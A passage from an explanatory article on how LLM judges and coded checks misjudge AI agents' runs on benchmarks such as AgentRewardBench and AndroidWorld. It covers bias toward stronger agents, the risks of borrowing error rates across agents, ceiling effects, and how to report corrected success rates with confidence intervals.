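Across the 30 judges, precision had a correlation of 0.00 with how well a judge ranked the combinations, while F1 and balanced accuracy had correlations of 0.90 and 0.87. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with J, since both depend on Se + Sp.

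These rank correlations probably overstate how well judges would order a real leaderboard. The 24 combinations come from only four models, each tested on six benchmarks, and their true success rates range from 14% to 89%. Ordering such different results is much easier than ranking ten agents that are a few points apart on the same tasks.

### Which agents the errors favour

To test whether detectors favour some agents, Li compared how often each detector passed different agents' failed runs on the same tasks, using 1,106 web runs from AgentRewardBench. All 15 detectors passed failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, more often than those by the other agents, by an average of 5.0 points. They passed failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. The reason may just be that a strong agent's failed runs look more like successes.

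This bias partly offsets the usual shrinkage because it favours an agent that is actually better. That may be why only 4 of 90 comparisons came out in the wrong order. In three of these, the judges reversed a true difference of 1.7 points. In the fourth, the benchmarks' own coded checks reversed a nine-point difference between Qwen and GPT-4o, so coded checks can also favour one agent over another.

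The pattern could be a coincidence with just four agents, but Li then found it in 35 versions of a coding agent. The judges read proposed software fixes, and the reference verdicts came from running tests. The correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges passed its failed attempts averaged 0.82 across three judges. The judges ranked the agents fairly well overall but had more trouble assessing small updates. When an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a high-effort setup, its success rate in the tests fell by 0.4 points, while two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. These numbers don't apply directly to GUI agents, because judges that see only a patch may make different mistakes from judges that see a phone's screen.

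Judges may also favour agents built on models from their own family, but the evidence is mixed. In the web runs, a Claude judge passed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Li made 14 such comparisons and considers the results compatible with little or no favouritism. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini in the phone benchmark *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from the agent's own provider did. This is a reason to try a judge from another provider, but the same-provider judge's lower agreement could come from harshness rather than favouritism.

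### The danger of borrowed error rates

Using error rates measured on one agent to correct every other agent's score saves labelling work, but those rates may not hold for the other agents. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid on new data if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether the answer is really correct. The web results suggest that this condition often fails. Li found that borrowing error rates from another agent increased the average error in a comparison from 4.3 points to 6.7. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) took each agent's error rates from the other agents in AgentRewardBench, and the corrected scores ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

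The correction makes things worse because it divides by J, which undoes the shrinkage but also enlarges any error caused by differences between the agents' error rates. With a J of 0.5, that error doubles.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example from multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

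### Near the ceiling

A detector that marks some successful runs as failures limits the score an agent can reach. A perfect agent's score equals the detector's recall (Se). The coded checks on OSWorld-Verified had a recall of about 0.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if that figure held for a perfect agent, it would score 86%. If two agents score near that level, the difference between them could come mainly from how often the checks misjudge each one.

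A score above the supposed limit casts doubt on the error rates. If IRA gave an agent 80%, the corrected success rate would be an impossible 103%. Either IRA recognises this agent's successes more easily than those in Shi and colleagues' tests, or the sample is too small.

How wrong failures affect a ranking depends on their cause. A task that no agent can complete lowers every agent's score equally and doesn't change the ranking, but a check that accepts only one method lowers the scores of agents that use another.

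Some recent systems complete over 90% of tasks on live Android benchmarks. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, an agent that passes 107 scores 92% and one that passes 110 scores 95%. If the checks wrongly rejected three of the first agent's runs and none of the second's, the two should be tied. A person could look for such errors by reviewing just the two agents' 15 failed runs.

Reviewing the passes takes longer. If someone checked 30 of the second agent's 110 passes and found no mistakes, up to about 10% of its passes, or around 11 runs, could still be wrong. That is far more than the three runs that separate the agents. To support a claim about a three-point lead at this level, researchers would have to review nearly all the runs or add many more tasks.

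### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark should publish human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs, including runs the detector passed, since only those can be false positives. The sample should cover the same tasks for every agent, so that a difference in error rates doesn't just reflect different tasks. Researchers can use these labels to report Se and Sp for each agent. Fiedler recommends giving confidence intervals for both, and for the difference in J between any two models being compared.

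The interval around a success rate should also include uncertainty about the detector. Most published intervals, where there are any, reflect only the number of tasks. For the corrected rate p, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

[q(1 − q)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of judged runs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled successes and failures used to estimate the error rates. They also make small adjustments for limited samples.

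Suppose IRA reports 70.3% for an agent on 300 tasks. The usual 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%, which excludes the true rate of 90% in the worked example. The corrected estimate is 90%, with an interval from about 79% to 100% if the error rates are estimated from 152 successes and 169 failures, as in Shi and colleagues' tests. Even an unlimited number of tasks would leave a margin of about eight points either way. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about Se, so the researchers should label more successful runs.

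When the agents' error rates differ, researchers can start from the human labels instead of using the formula. Suppose people label 80 of an agent's 300 runs and find that 85% succeeded, while the detector passes 66% of those 80 and 70% of all 300. The labelled runs seem to have been slightly harder than average, so researchers add the four-point difference, and the estimate becomes 85 + (70 − 66) = 89%. PPI++, the version that Li and Fiedler tested, multiplies this adjustment by a weight, which is smaller when the detector is less informative.

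Li used the web runs to simulate audits in which people label both agents' attempts at the same tasks. The 95% intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true difference between the agents in just 77% of comparisons. Adding human labels for 80 tasks raised this to 94%. These combined intervals were only 13% narrower than intervals based on the human labels alone, so most of the precision came from the human labels. If the combined interval for the difference between two agents includes zero, the leaderboard should show them as tied.
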